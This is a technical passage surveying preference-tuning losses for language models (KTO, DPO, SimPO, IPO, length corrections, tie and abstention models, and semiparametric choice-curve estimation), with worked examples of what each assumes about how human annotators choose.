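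In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They argue that the biases built into alignment losses have analogues in prospect theory, and that such losses may work partly because they reflect human biases. DPO's loss does resemble loss aversion in that it changes more for a fall than for an equal rise. Let z be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Raising z from 0 to 1 improves the log-likelihood by 0.38, while lowering it from 0 to −1 worsens it by 0.62. But this asymmetry comes from the logarithm of the logistic function and would be the same if a computer program had produced the labels, so it is not evidence that annotators are averse to losses.

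KTO does not need pairs. Each response has a label of desirable or undesirable, and, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, the method compares its implicit reward h(y) with a reference point z₀ based on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Up to constants, the loss is

- λ_D [1 − σ(h(y) − z₀)] for a desirable response,
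- λ_U σ(h(y) − z₀) for an undesirable response.

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. According to *SLIME* (2026), they let KTO handle data with far more of one kind than the other.

This loss measures how valuable the model's output would be to a person, not the negative log probability of a label. The difference matters when annotators disagree. Suppose 75% of annotators call a response desirable, both weights equal 1 and the reference point is fixed. The average loss is then 0.75(1 − s) + 0.25s = 0.75 − 0.5s, where s is σ(h(y) − z₀), and it keeps falling until s reaches 1. A likelihood loss would be lowest at s = 0.75. KTO therefore favours the majority verdict instead of reproducing the disagreement, as a model of how labels arise must. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO still matched or outperformed preference-based methods in their experiments.

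## What do other choices of f and g assume about annotators?

The functions f and g can describe how annotators turn an ideal distribution p* into choices. A trainer can also pick them to control which policy training produces, so a pair that is useful for training may still describe annotators poorly.

### Luce's rule for whole responses

With f = 1 and g = 0, a model's score for a response is log π(y). *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a training method with this score, called inclusive learning from human feedback. The method is meant to make a model reproduce the range of answers that a population prefers, instead of always giving the majority's favourite. In a small experiment with two possible responses, the population wanted the first 2/3 of the time, and the starting model produced it 77%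 of the time. Inclusive learning brought this rate to 2/3, while reinforcement learning either drifted towards always giving the first response or, with a strong KL penalty, stayed close to 77%.

DPO could not have reached 2/3 either. For Luce annotators, its product of experts gives the first response a probability of 87% when β = 1 and more than 77% for every β. So if annotators follow Luce's rule and the trainer wants to reproduce p*, f = 1 and g = 0 is the right choice.

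Each response in this experiment was a single token, so length could not matter. In longer responses, almost every added token lowers the probability of the whole response. Suppose an ideal assistant gives a short answer 1% of the time, choosing equally among 10 wordings, and a long answer 99% of the time, choosing equally among a million. Each short wording then has a probability of 0.1%, and each long one about 0.0001%. An annotator who followed Luce's rule with this distribution would pick any short answer over any long one 99.9% of the time, although the ideal assistant hardly ever writes short answers.

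Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with a simulated annotator. Its p* was a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and the sentences it compared came from a model trained on all lengths up to 50. Under Luce's rule, the annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 in 97% of comparisons.

If real annotators lack this bias towards short responses, training with f = 1 and g = 0 makes the model write longer text. Suppose one response has 50 tokens and another has 100, and both have an average log probability of −2 per token, so the totals are −100 and −200. If annotators like both equally, the loss is lowest when the totals are equal. If the short response's total stays at −100, the long response's average has to rise to −1, which raises a typical token's probability from 0.14 to 0.37. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024)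 found that a model trained on unnormalised log probabilities produced long, repetitive text.

DPO avoids this at the start of training, because every implicit reward is zero whatever the length. The problem can return later because log-ratios add up over tokens (*SteadyThought*, 2026). If the policy makes every token 1% more probable than the reference policy does, a 100-token response gains a log-ratio of about 1 and a 300-token response gains about 3. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between response length and average log probability on held-out text was 0.82 for the model trained on unnormalised log probabilities and 0.59 for DPO.

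### Dividing by length

Dumoulin and colleagues propose f(y) = 1/|y| and g = 0, where |y| is the number of tokens. The score is then the average log probability per token, and the weight of a response is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p(A ≻ B) = p*(A)^(1/|A|) / [p*(A)^(1/|A|) + p*(B)^(1/|B|)]

Suppose response A has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and response B has four tokens, each with probability 0.6. The whole responses have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.13, so an annotator who follows Luce's rule picks A 66% of the time. After length normalisation, the weights are 0.5 and 0.6, and the annotator picks A 45% of the time.

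Training can still recover p*, because the theorem for shared f and g lets f vary between responses. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one with two tokens and one with four, and their probabilities under p* are 0.36 and 0.64. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.894, so the annotator picks the shorter one 40% of the time. A trainer can infer from this that the longer response's weight is 1.49 times the shorter one's. If t is the shorter one's weight, the two probabilities must sum to one, so t² + (1.49t)⁴ = 1. The positive solution is t = 0.6, which gives back 0.36 and 0.64.

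In Dumoulin and colleagues' simulation, the annotator trained on long sentences preferred short ones 97% of the time before length normalisation and 5% of the time after it. An annotator whose p* was the model trained on all lengths was still not indifferent to length after normalisation. It preferred short sentences to long ones 36% of the time, down from 99% under Luce's rule.

Setting f = 1/|y| assumes that annotators judge a text by its average quality. If a wrong word makes one token 1,000 times less probable, it halves the odds that the annotator picks the response when the response has 10 tokens, but lowers them by only 7% when it has 100. That may be realistic for a clumsy phrase, but a wrong drug dose does as much harm in a long answer as in a short one. Predictable filler also raises the average. If a response has 10 tokens with an average log probability of −2, adding 10 tokens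 with an average of −0.1 raises the average to −1.05, and the annotator in this model would pick the padded version over the original 72% of the time.

### A weighted geometric mean

Dumoulin and colleagues also give a choice of f and g that makes no claim to describe annotators. They assume that annotators follow Luce's rule and deliberately give the model different functions:

f(y) = 1/w and g(y) = (1 − 1/w) log π_ref(y), with w between 0 and 1.

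Setting the model's score equal to log p*(y), up to a constant, and rearranging gives

log π(y) = (1 − w) log π_ref(y) + w log p*(y) + constant,

so the policy is a weighted geometric mean of the reference policy and p*. As w rises from 0 to 1, it moves from one to the other.

In the earlier example, the reference policy was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the Luce annotator's p* was (0.14, 0.29, 0.57). With w = 0.5, the geometric mean is (0.298, 0.326, 0.376). DPO with β = 2, which has the same f, gives (0.38, 0.32, 0.30), so the annotator's least favourite response is still the most common. The difference comes from g, which is −log π_ref for the geometric mean and −2 log π_ref for DPO.

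This gives the trainer a more predictable control than β, but only if the annotators follow Luce's rule. If they don't, the trainer mixes the reference policy with a distribution that is just the annotators' weights normalised over all possible texts, which may not be how anyone wants a model to write.

### SimPO and its margin

SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, uses the score (β/|y|) log π(y), so f(y) = β/|y| and g = 0. *RainbowPO* (2024) lists three ways SimPO differs from DPO: it normalises by length, needs no reference model and subtracts a margin.

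Meng and colleagues chose the new score mainly to match text generation, which they argue roughly follows average log probability, while DPO trains a log-ratio. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. Dropping the reference model also cut running time by about 20%.

SimPO's score has no term that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence between the two, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large language models. They warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates.

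The margin γ is a positive number that changes the choice probability to

p(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − γ),

where r is SimPO's score. No choice of f and g can produce this. A constant added to g cancels in the difference between two scores, and swapping the responses reverses the sign of that difference, so the two choice probabilities always sum to one. With the margin they sum to less. If the scores are equal and γ = 1, each response has a 27% chance of being the winner, which leaves 46% unaccounted for. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, allow for such a gap by letting annotators decline to choose.

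Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a margin home advantage. In sport, however, the home team is known before the match, so the chances of a home win and an away win still sum to one. SimPO subtracts the margin from the winning response's reward, and nobody knows which response that is until the annotator has chosen.

The margin also exaggerates the differences between responses. If 75% of labels favour A over B, setting γ = 1 raises the best score difference from 1.10 to 1.78. Without a margin, a difference of 1.78 would correspond to 86% of labels favouring A.

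Subtracting a margin γ from the score difference in the logistic loss creates a mismatch even with annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. Suppose their odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and therefore 9 to 1 for A over C. With γ = 1, the score differences that minimise the loss for each pair separately are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10. No set of scores gives all three, because the difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 3.56. The fitted scores therefore depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

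The margin is therefore a training device, and it can be useful. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, SimPO won 21.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 15.1% for DPO. SimPO won 16.8% without the margin and 11.9% without length normalisation.

### A length term in g

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead correct for length through g. They subtract α|y| from the reward in the KL objective, where α is the penalty per token. The optimal policy becomes

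π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r(y) − α|y|]/β).

They assume that annotators still choose according to r. Solving for it gives

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + α|y| + constant,

so f(y) = β and g(y) = −β log π_ref(y) + α|y|.

The length term is negative in the trainer's objective but positive in the annotator's score, which implies that annotators favour longer text. With α = 0.01, they would pick a response that is 100 tokens longer at odds of 2.7 to 1 if the two log-ratios were equal. If annotators have exactly this bias, so that r is quality plus α|y|, the length terms cancel in the policy and only quality remains. If annotators don't care about length, the policy gets a length penalty that doesn't reflect their preferences. With β = 0.1, that penalty multiplies a response's probability by 0.37 for every 10 extra tokens.

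Human annotators seem to slightly prefer longer text. Park and colleagues report that preferred replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. DPO turned this small difference into answers about twice as long as those in the data.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that α = 0.01, which Park and colleagues used for the Anthropic data, is far larger than the annotators' own length bias. Reply lengths in that data have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If choices depended only on length and the lengths of paired replies were independent, a difference of 3.9 tokens would correspond to an α of about 0.0007. Replies to the same prompt probably have similar lengths, which would raise the estimate, but the correlation would have to be above 0.9 for α to reach 0.01. Most of the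 penalty must therefore counteract lengthening that arises during training.

The penalty worked well for that purpose. Models trained with it and a small β wrote answers about as long as those from models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on the Anthropic dialogues and almost 15% higher on the summaries. GPT-4, which tends to favour longer text, judged the answers.

For each method, the table gives f and g and the annotator they would describe if taken literally. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) also writes DPO and SimPO as scores, and classifies DPO, SimPO and length-regularised DPO as three different objectives.

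| Method | f(y) | g(y) | Annotator, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive learning | 1 | 0 | Strongly favours short text |
| DPO | β | −β log π_ref(y) | Judges improvement over the reference policy |
| Geometric mean | 1/w | (1 − 1/w) log π_ref(y) | Judges improvement, with some credit for typical text |
| SimPO without its margin | β/\|y\| | 0 | Judges average quality per token |
| Length-regularised DPO | β | −β log π_ref(y) + α\|y\| | Judges improvement and likes longer text |

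### How a practitioner could choose

Data on length can rule out Luce's rule for whole responses, which predicts a strong preference for short text, whereas human datasets show a slight preference for long text. Length normalisation (f = 1/|y|) and a length term in g (α|y|) both remain possible. An experiment could distinguish them by asking annotators to compare two equally long responses, one of which contains an error, with short pairs for some annotators and long pairs for others. Under length normalisation, the same error should matter less in long responses. The length term cancels when the lengths are equal, so it predicts no such change.

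Practitioners could also test how well each choice of f and g predicts held-out labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all the choices that have no margin would predict equally well. With limited data, the test shows which score generalises best from the training pairs. But an f and g could predict best because they suit the network, even if no annotator thinks that way.

The comparison also depends on how prediction is measured. Meng and colleagues measured accuracy as how often the chosen response in a held-out pair had the higher score, and SimPO was more accurate than DPO. SimPO's accuracy kept rising as they increased its margin, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Predictions of 51% and 99% count the same towards accuracy, so accuracy can improve while the predicted choice probabilities get worse. The average log loss would show this, provided the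 margin is left out and the probabilities sum to one.

Benchmark scores are even less informative about annotators. In Meng and colleagues' main experiments, models supplied the labels. For the instruction-tuned models, a ranking model called PairRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the training pair. SimPO's success on such data can't show that people judge responses by the average quality of their tokens.

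Rankings of the methods also change when the labelling procedure stays the same. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, running each method five times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. Both model sizes trained on pairs from self-play, so a change in how annotators choose can't explain the reversal.

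SimPO's poor result on the small model may come from its settings. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. With Li's values, a pair reaches the margin only when the average log probabilities differ by 5, meaning a typical token in the chosen response is about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected response. With β = 2 and the same γ, a difference of 0.25 is enough.

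A more recent comparison favours length normalisation. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), SimPO won 63.0% of comparisons with DPO, while DPO with a fixed margin won 52.2%. A new method that combines length normalisation with a margin adjusted for uncertainty won 64.7%, and 60.3% without length normalisation. These results come from a single random seed, and the new method also rescales its scores, so length normalisation may not account for the whole gain.

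Mathematical arguments do not settle the choice either. Zhou and colleagues derive both length corrections by finding the single probability that best summarises a response's token probabilities. They get SimPO's average when they measure the fit with the KL divergence, and a length term like Park and colleagues' α|y| when they use the Itakura-Saito divergence.

They also prove, more generally, that any strictly increasing curve that turns a score difference into a training loss is compatible with every model of choice in their framework. The curve combines a rule for how people choose with a penalty for wrong predictions, so a different rule can give the same curve if the penalty changes to match. A loss that trains good models is therefore not evidence that annotators follow the choice rule used to derive it.

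## Must annotators follow the logistic curve?

A choice curve turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability. DPO uses the logistic curve, so a 75% majority for A over B implies a score difference of 1.10. With another curve, the same majority would imply a different score difference.

The spacing of the scores matters, but their unit matters little because a trainer can change β to compensate. The table shows the score difference each majority implies under three curves, as a multiple of the difference for a 75% majority. The probit curve is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, and the linear curve is a straight line from 0 to 1.

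| Share of annotators who pick A | Logistic | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 1.96 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 2 |

### Random utility

Economists often derive choice curves from random utility. An annotator has a stable utility u(y) for each response, but on each occasion perceives it with random noise, as u(y) + ε, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. The noise can also represent differences between people around a common average, as Kallus (2025) describes it in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. The annotator picks A over B whenever ε_B − ε_A is less than u(A) − u(B), so the choice curve is the cumulative distribution function of ε_B − ε_A.

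Gumbel noise produces the logistic curve. A Gumbel variable has P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t)), which means that exp(−ε) has an exponential distribution, the usual model of the waiting time for a random event. Picking the largest u(y) + ε is the same as picking the smallest exp(−u(y)) × exp(−ε), and this product is the waiting time for an event that happens at rate exp(u(y)). The choice is therefore a race between two random events, and A comes first with probability

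exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))],

which is the Bradley-Terry rule.

Normal noise produces the probit curve. If each ε is normal with variance 1/2, the difference has variance 1, and the choice probability is Φ(u(A) − u(B)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Normal noise arises when many small influences add up, while Gumbel noise typically arises when the noise is the largest of many random values. There is no obvious reason why an annotator's lapses of attention and passing moods should produce Gumbel noise rather than normal noise.

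The two curves are nevertheless very similar. If we multiply the utility difference by 1.7 before applying the logistic function, the result never differs from the probit curve by more than one percentage point. The relative difference is large only when one response is much better than the other. At a utility difference of 4, a probit annotator picks the worse response about once in 32,000 comparisons, whereas the rescaled logistic curve predicts once in 900.

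### A probit annotator

Suppose a probit annotator gives responses A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The annotator picks B over A with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, C over B equally often, and C over A with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%. The corresponding log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76. No set of DPO scores fits all three pairs, because the score differences between A and B and between B and C would add up to 3.34, while the difference between A and C would have to be 3.76.

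If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit predicts 84.9% for each step and 96.9% for C over A, so each prediction is off by less than one percentage point. An error this small would be hard to detect. Even if we knew the single-step probabilities exactly, we would need well over a thousand labels on the pair of A and C to distinguish the 97.7% from the 96.6% that the logistic curve implies.

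The policy still depends on which pairs annotators see, as it does whenever choices break the Bradley-Terry rule. The fitted difference between C and A is 3.34 if annotators compare only neighbouring responses, and 3.76 if they compare A with B and A with C. With β = 0.5, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of C over A by about 790 in the first case and 1,850 in the second. Either factor makes C far more common than A unless the reference policy almost never produces C, so replacing the logistic curve with the probit does little harm here.

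### Near-certain labels

The logistic curve reaches 100% only at an infinite score difference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) bases its main objection to DPO on this fact. If annotators always pick A over B, no finite score difference fits the data, and the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability for B approaches zero. This happens for every β, so a developer who chose a very large β to keep the model close to the reference policy would still get a model that never produces B if training ran for long enough.

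The problem arises when the labels on a pair are unanimous, even if annotators in general would disagree. If annotators pick A 80% of the time, three labels on the pair will all favour A about half the time. In a dataset with one label per pair, such as Anthropic's, the labels on each pair are always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the separate reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can stop training early.

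Their remedy starts from a more general objective,

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution that supplied the training responses, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry rule holds, choosing Ψ(p) = log [p/(1 − p)] gives the same optimal policy as DPO. This function has no upper limit. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so the policy maximises its average win rate, which can never exceed 1. The KL penalty therefore always has an effect.

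Let h be the log-ratio of policy to reference policy for the chosen response minus the log-ratio for the rejected one. The IPO loss for one label is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))².

Each label thus pulls h towards a fixed, finite target. If annotators pick A over B with probability p, the average loss for that pair is lowest when βh = p − 1/2, where h now compares A with B. This is the linear curve in the table. With β = 0.1 and annotators picking A 99% of the time, IPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by about 134, and DPO multiplies them by about 10²⁰.

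Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on bandit problems, in which a learner picks from a short list of actions. In one test there were three actions and one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps at several values of β, with ten random seeds for each. DPO always ended up choosing only a. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was larger. Solving the IPO loss for a uniform reference policy and β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for a, b and c. The experiment confirms that DPO ignores β when training runs to convergence on such labels. It can't show how often this happens in language models, which share parameters between responses and usually train for only a few passes over the data.

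IPO doesn't need the logistic curve because it aims to raise the average win rate, but a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. In the probit example, if the training responses are equally often A, B and C, the average win rate of C is 0.27 higher than that of B. If 80% of the responses are A and 10% each are B and C, the gap shrinks to 0.18, because B and C are then mostly compared with A, which both usually beat. IPO would then separate B and C less, even though the annotator's opinion of them had not changed. The same would happen with an annotator who followed the logistic curve exactly, whereas DPO's solution for that annotator would stay the same.

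### Annotators who declare a tie

Annotators may also find two responses equally good, but the Bradley-Terry rule allows only two outcomes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapt two older extensions of the rule to DPO. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, this gives

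p(A ≻ B) = σ(d − α) and p(B ≻ A) = σ(−d − α),

with the remaining probability going to ties. The formula for a win has the same form as SimPO's margin. Davidson's model of 1970 instead gives a tie its own weight, proportional to the geometric mean of the weights of A and B. This leaves the odds between a win for A and a win for B as they were under Luce's choice rule.

Chen and colleagues set the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models so that equally good responses tie half the time. If response A has three times the weight of response B, the Rao-Kupper model then predicts 50% wins for A, 10% wins for B and 40% ties. Davidson's model predicts 40%, 13% and 46%.

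The difference matters because developers often discard ties. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs with similar responses before training with DPO. The remaining labels fit the Bradley-Terry rule exactly if annotators follow Davidson's model, but not if they follow the Rao-Kupper model. Suppose A has three times the weight of B, and B three times the weight of C. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the odds among comparisons with a winner could be 5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, but 21 to 1 for A over C instead of the 25 to 1 that the logistic curve requires.

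In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. In their experiments on Reddit summaries, they treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward difference for each prompt as a tie.

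Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly better response marked as the winner, kept the model closer to the reference policy but made its output worse. The two extended versions were trained on the same pairs, with the ties labelled as ties. They performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy.

The implicit rewards on new pairs of translations show why ties help. After training on clear pairs with β = 0.1, DPO's reward differences on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model often gave one of two nearly equal translations a probability close to 1 of being better. With the Rao-Kupper version, the mean was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. This version also classified 73.1% of pairs correctly as wins or ties under the Rao-Kupper formulas, compared with 60.1%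 for DPO trained on clear pairs.

The experimenters used a quality measure or an earlier DPO model to identify these ties, rather than having people declare them, and fixed the tie rate for equal responses at one half instead of estimating it. The results are good evidence for training on ties, but they can't show whether human annotators behave as Rao and Kupper or as Davidson supposed.

### Choice axioms and abstention

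In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou and colleagues derive choice curves from axioms instead of from a type of noise. They let annotators abstain, so the probabilities of picking A and of picking B can add up to less than one. They also add lotteries to the options, such as one that yields A with probability α and B otherwise. The probability of picking this lottery over C is the weighted average of the probabilities of picking A over C and B over C. An older theory required a continuum of options, which the lotteries provide by filling the gaps between a finite number of responses.

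Several axioms restrict when people abstain:

- Nobody abstains between two copies of the same option.
- If people prefer both a zoo and a maze to a library, and abstain in neither comparison, they don't abstain between the zoo and the maze. The same holds if they prefer the library to both.
- If people pick one option over another at least half the time, a chain of intermediate options connects the two. Nobody abstains between neighbours in the chain, and people pick each option over the next at least half the time.

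Another axiom, monotonicity, concerns the strength of preferences. Suppose people pick A over B at least as often as D over E, and B over C at least as often as E over F. They must then pick A over C at least as often as D over F. From these axioms, Zhou and colleagues prove that

p(A ≻ B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where u is a score and F is a strictly increasing curve with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1.

Monotonicity is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply. The probit annotator satisfies it, but an annotator who picks A over B and B over C 75% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time, does not. B would need a higher score than C, so A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. No increasing curve fits these choices. The probit annotator's choices do fit a set of scores, but through a different curve from the logistic one that DPO assumes.

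The rule about identical options implies F(0) = 1/2, so annotators can't abstain between two different responses with equal scores either. Rao-Kupper annotators break this rule because they tie half the time when scores are equal. A logistic curve shifted by a positive margin breaks it too. Zhou and colleagues count margins as compatible with their framework because the shifted curve satisfies F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1, but that condition alone doesn't guarantee the axioms. In their framework, abstention represents options that are hard to compare, not options that are equally good.

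### Can any loss go with any choice curve?

The main theorem in *DPO Unchained* concerns proper losses. A loss for predicted probabilities is proper if its average is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Such a loss has two parts, one for when the event happens and one for when it doesn't. For the log loss, these are −log q and −log(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability.

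A preference training loss can be written as ψ(−d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's and ψ is an increasing function. For DPO, ψ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). Zhou and colleagues say that every strictly increasing ψ is compatible with every choice curve in their framework. They mean that, once the curve has turned score differences into probabilities, some strictly proper loss has ψ as one of its parts. They conclude that designers of training methods can ignore the model of human choice.

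A single pair is enough to test that conclusion. Suppose annotators pick B over A with probability p, and d is now the score of B minus the score of A. B is the winner in a share p of the examples and A in the rest, so the average loss is

p ψ(−d) + (1 − p) ψ(d).

The annotators' choice curve affects this formula only through p, so DPO's loss is lowest at d = log [p/(1 − p)] whatever curve we assume. For the probit annotator, p is 84.1% and the true utility difference is 1, but the loss is lowest at d = 1.67. Predicting the annotator's choices from this value with the probit curve would give Φ(1.67) = 95%, whereas a proper loss would have led to 84.1%.

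The proof explains the discrepancy. It sets one part of the proper loss, ℓ₀, equal to ψ after converting probabilities back to score differences. It then constructs the other part, ℓ₁, so that the two together are proper. When both are differentiable, their slopes satisfy

ℓ₁′(q) = −[(1 − q)/q] ℓ₀′(q).

Training would correctly recover the probit annotator's utility difference of 1 if it used ℓ₀ when B won and ℓ₁ when A won. But the winner is listed first in every training example and the loss always applies ψ, so ℓ₁ is never used. Without abstention, the two procedures agree when the loss is symmetric, meaning ℓ₁(q) = ℓ₀(1 − q). The log loss with the logistic curve meets this condition, but the loss constructed for the probit curve does not.

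Setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives the choice curve that a loss assumes in effect:

p = ψ′(d) / [ψ′(d) + ψ′(−d)].

DPO's loss gives the logistic curve, IPO's squared loss gives a linear one, and the exponential loss, exp(−d), gives a logistic curve that is twice as steep. For the special case where the curve matches the loss, Zhou and colleagues pair DPO with the logistic curve and IPO with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.

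The theorem therefore implies that a doubtful model of choice is not enough reason to reject a loss derived from it, since each admissible curve also has a proper loss that contains it. It doesn't follow that training with the loss recovers annotators' scores whichever of these curves they follow.

Zhou and colleagues also use the theorem to argue for non-convex losses, whose slope can level off for badly misjudged pairs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with three such losses and compared each with the exponential loss on AlpacaEval 2. These won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons, averaged over two runs, so some non-convex losses can evidently train a usable model.

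### Estimating the curve from the labels

A trainer who doesn't know the choice curve can estimate it together with the policy. Kallus assumes that

p(A ≻ B) = Ψ(t), where t = log [π(A)/π_ref(A)] − log [π(B)/π_ref(B)],

and lets Ψ, here the choice curve, be any function that rises from 0 to 1. There is no separate β, because stretching the curve has the same effect. The trainer instead sets a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, and after training rescales the log-ratios to meet it.

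The labels can't determine the scale of t, since doubling every score difference and stretching the curve to match leaves all probabilities unchanged. They can usually rule out other distortions, because the differences between A and B and between B and C must add up to the difference between A and C. Any function m that distorts the differences must therefore satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that do so are m(t) = at, with a positive. Kallus proves that the labels identify the target policy, provided the data contain enough variety in the differences among at least three responses. In the probit example, the two equal frequencies of 84.1% place B halfway between A and C under any increasing curve.

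Kallus develops three training methods:

- Profiling finds, for each candidate policy, the non-decreasing curve that makes the labels most probable. In practice, training alternates between fitting the curve and updating the policy.
- Orthogonalisation estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar values of t. Errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. This method can return scores with the wrong sign, so the trainer has to check afterwards that higher scores go with winning.
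- Ranking tries to give pairs in which the second response won a higher t than pairs in which it lost, where t is the second response's score minus the first's. It never estimates the curve. A practical version resembles DPO but adds the score differences of two labelled pairs before applying the logistic loss.

Kallus proves that the profiled policy converges to the target as labels accumulate, but doesn't prove a rate. For one rich class of policies, the error of the orthogonalised method shrinks roughly like n to the power −1/4, where n is the number of labels, and that of the ranking method like n to the power −1/12. Halving the error bound would take about 16 times as many labels with the orthogonalised method and about 4,000 times as many with the ranking method. These theorems assume that the policy class contains the target and that training finds the exact optimum, which isn't guaranteed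 for neural networks.

To test the methods, Kallus simulated annotators whose curve departs from the logistic by an adjustable amount. At the largest departure, they pick the better response 56% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, 94% when they differ by 2 and 99.9% when they differ by 3. Each of the 1,000 simulations used 1,000 labelled pairs and ten possible responses.

All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the curve departed from the logistic, DPO's average reward at a fixed KL divergence fell, and so did that of the ranking method, which uses a logistic loss in practice. Profiling was less accurate overall, but its results changed little. Orthogonalisation gave the best results throughout. Some plausible curves therefore noticeably harm DPO, although the probit curve does not.

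A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and the same adjustable curve turned them into labels. DPO again got worse as the curve departed from the logistic, while the new methods degraded less. Profiling and orthogonalisation gave noisy results at this scale, and the ranking method was the most stable of the three. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. He chose the annotator's curve in advance in both experiments, so neither measures the curve that people follow.

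All three methods also assume that one curve applies to every prompt and every pair. People may choose almost at random between two poems but agree about two answers to a sum, even when the utility differences are the same. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption, which lets the curve vary as long as annotators pick each response half the time when the utilities are equal. The labels then show which response in each pair has the higher utility, but generally not by how much, and the optimal policy depends on the size of the difference.

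## What does DPO learn when annotators disagree or prefer in cycles?

Preference datasets often pool labels from many people, and DPO treats them as the choices of one annotator. Even if every person follows the Bradley-Terry rule, the pooled labels generally do not. Suppose half the labels come from someone who picks A over B and B over C at odds of 3 to 1, and therefore A over C at odds of 9 to 1. The other half come from someone who picks at random. Averaging their choice probabilities gives 62.5% for both A over B and B over C, and 70% for A over C. A single Bradley-Terry annotator who picked A over B and B over C 62.5% of the time would pick A over C 73.5% of the time.

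Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that such mixtures need not follow the rule. Their proof uses the fact that a Bradley-Terry annotator is equally likely to produce a cycle of choices in either direction:

p(A ≻ B) p(B ≻ C) p(C ≻ A) = p(A ≻ C) p(C ≻ B) p(B ≻ A).

For the pooled labels in the example, the left side is 0.117 and the right side is 0.098.

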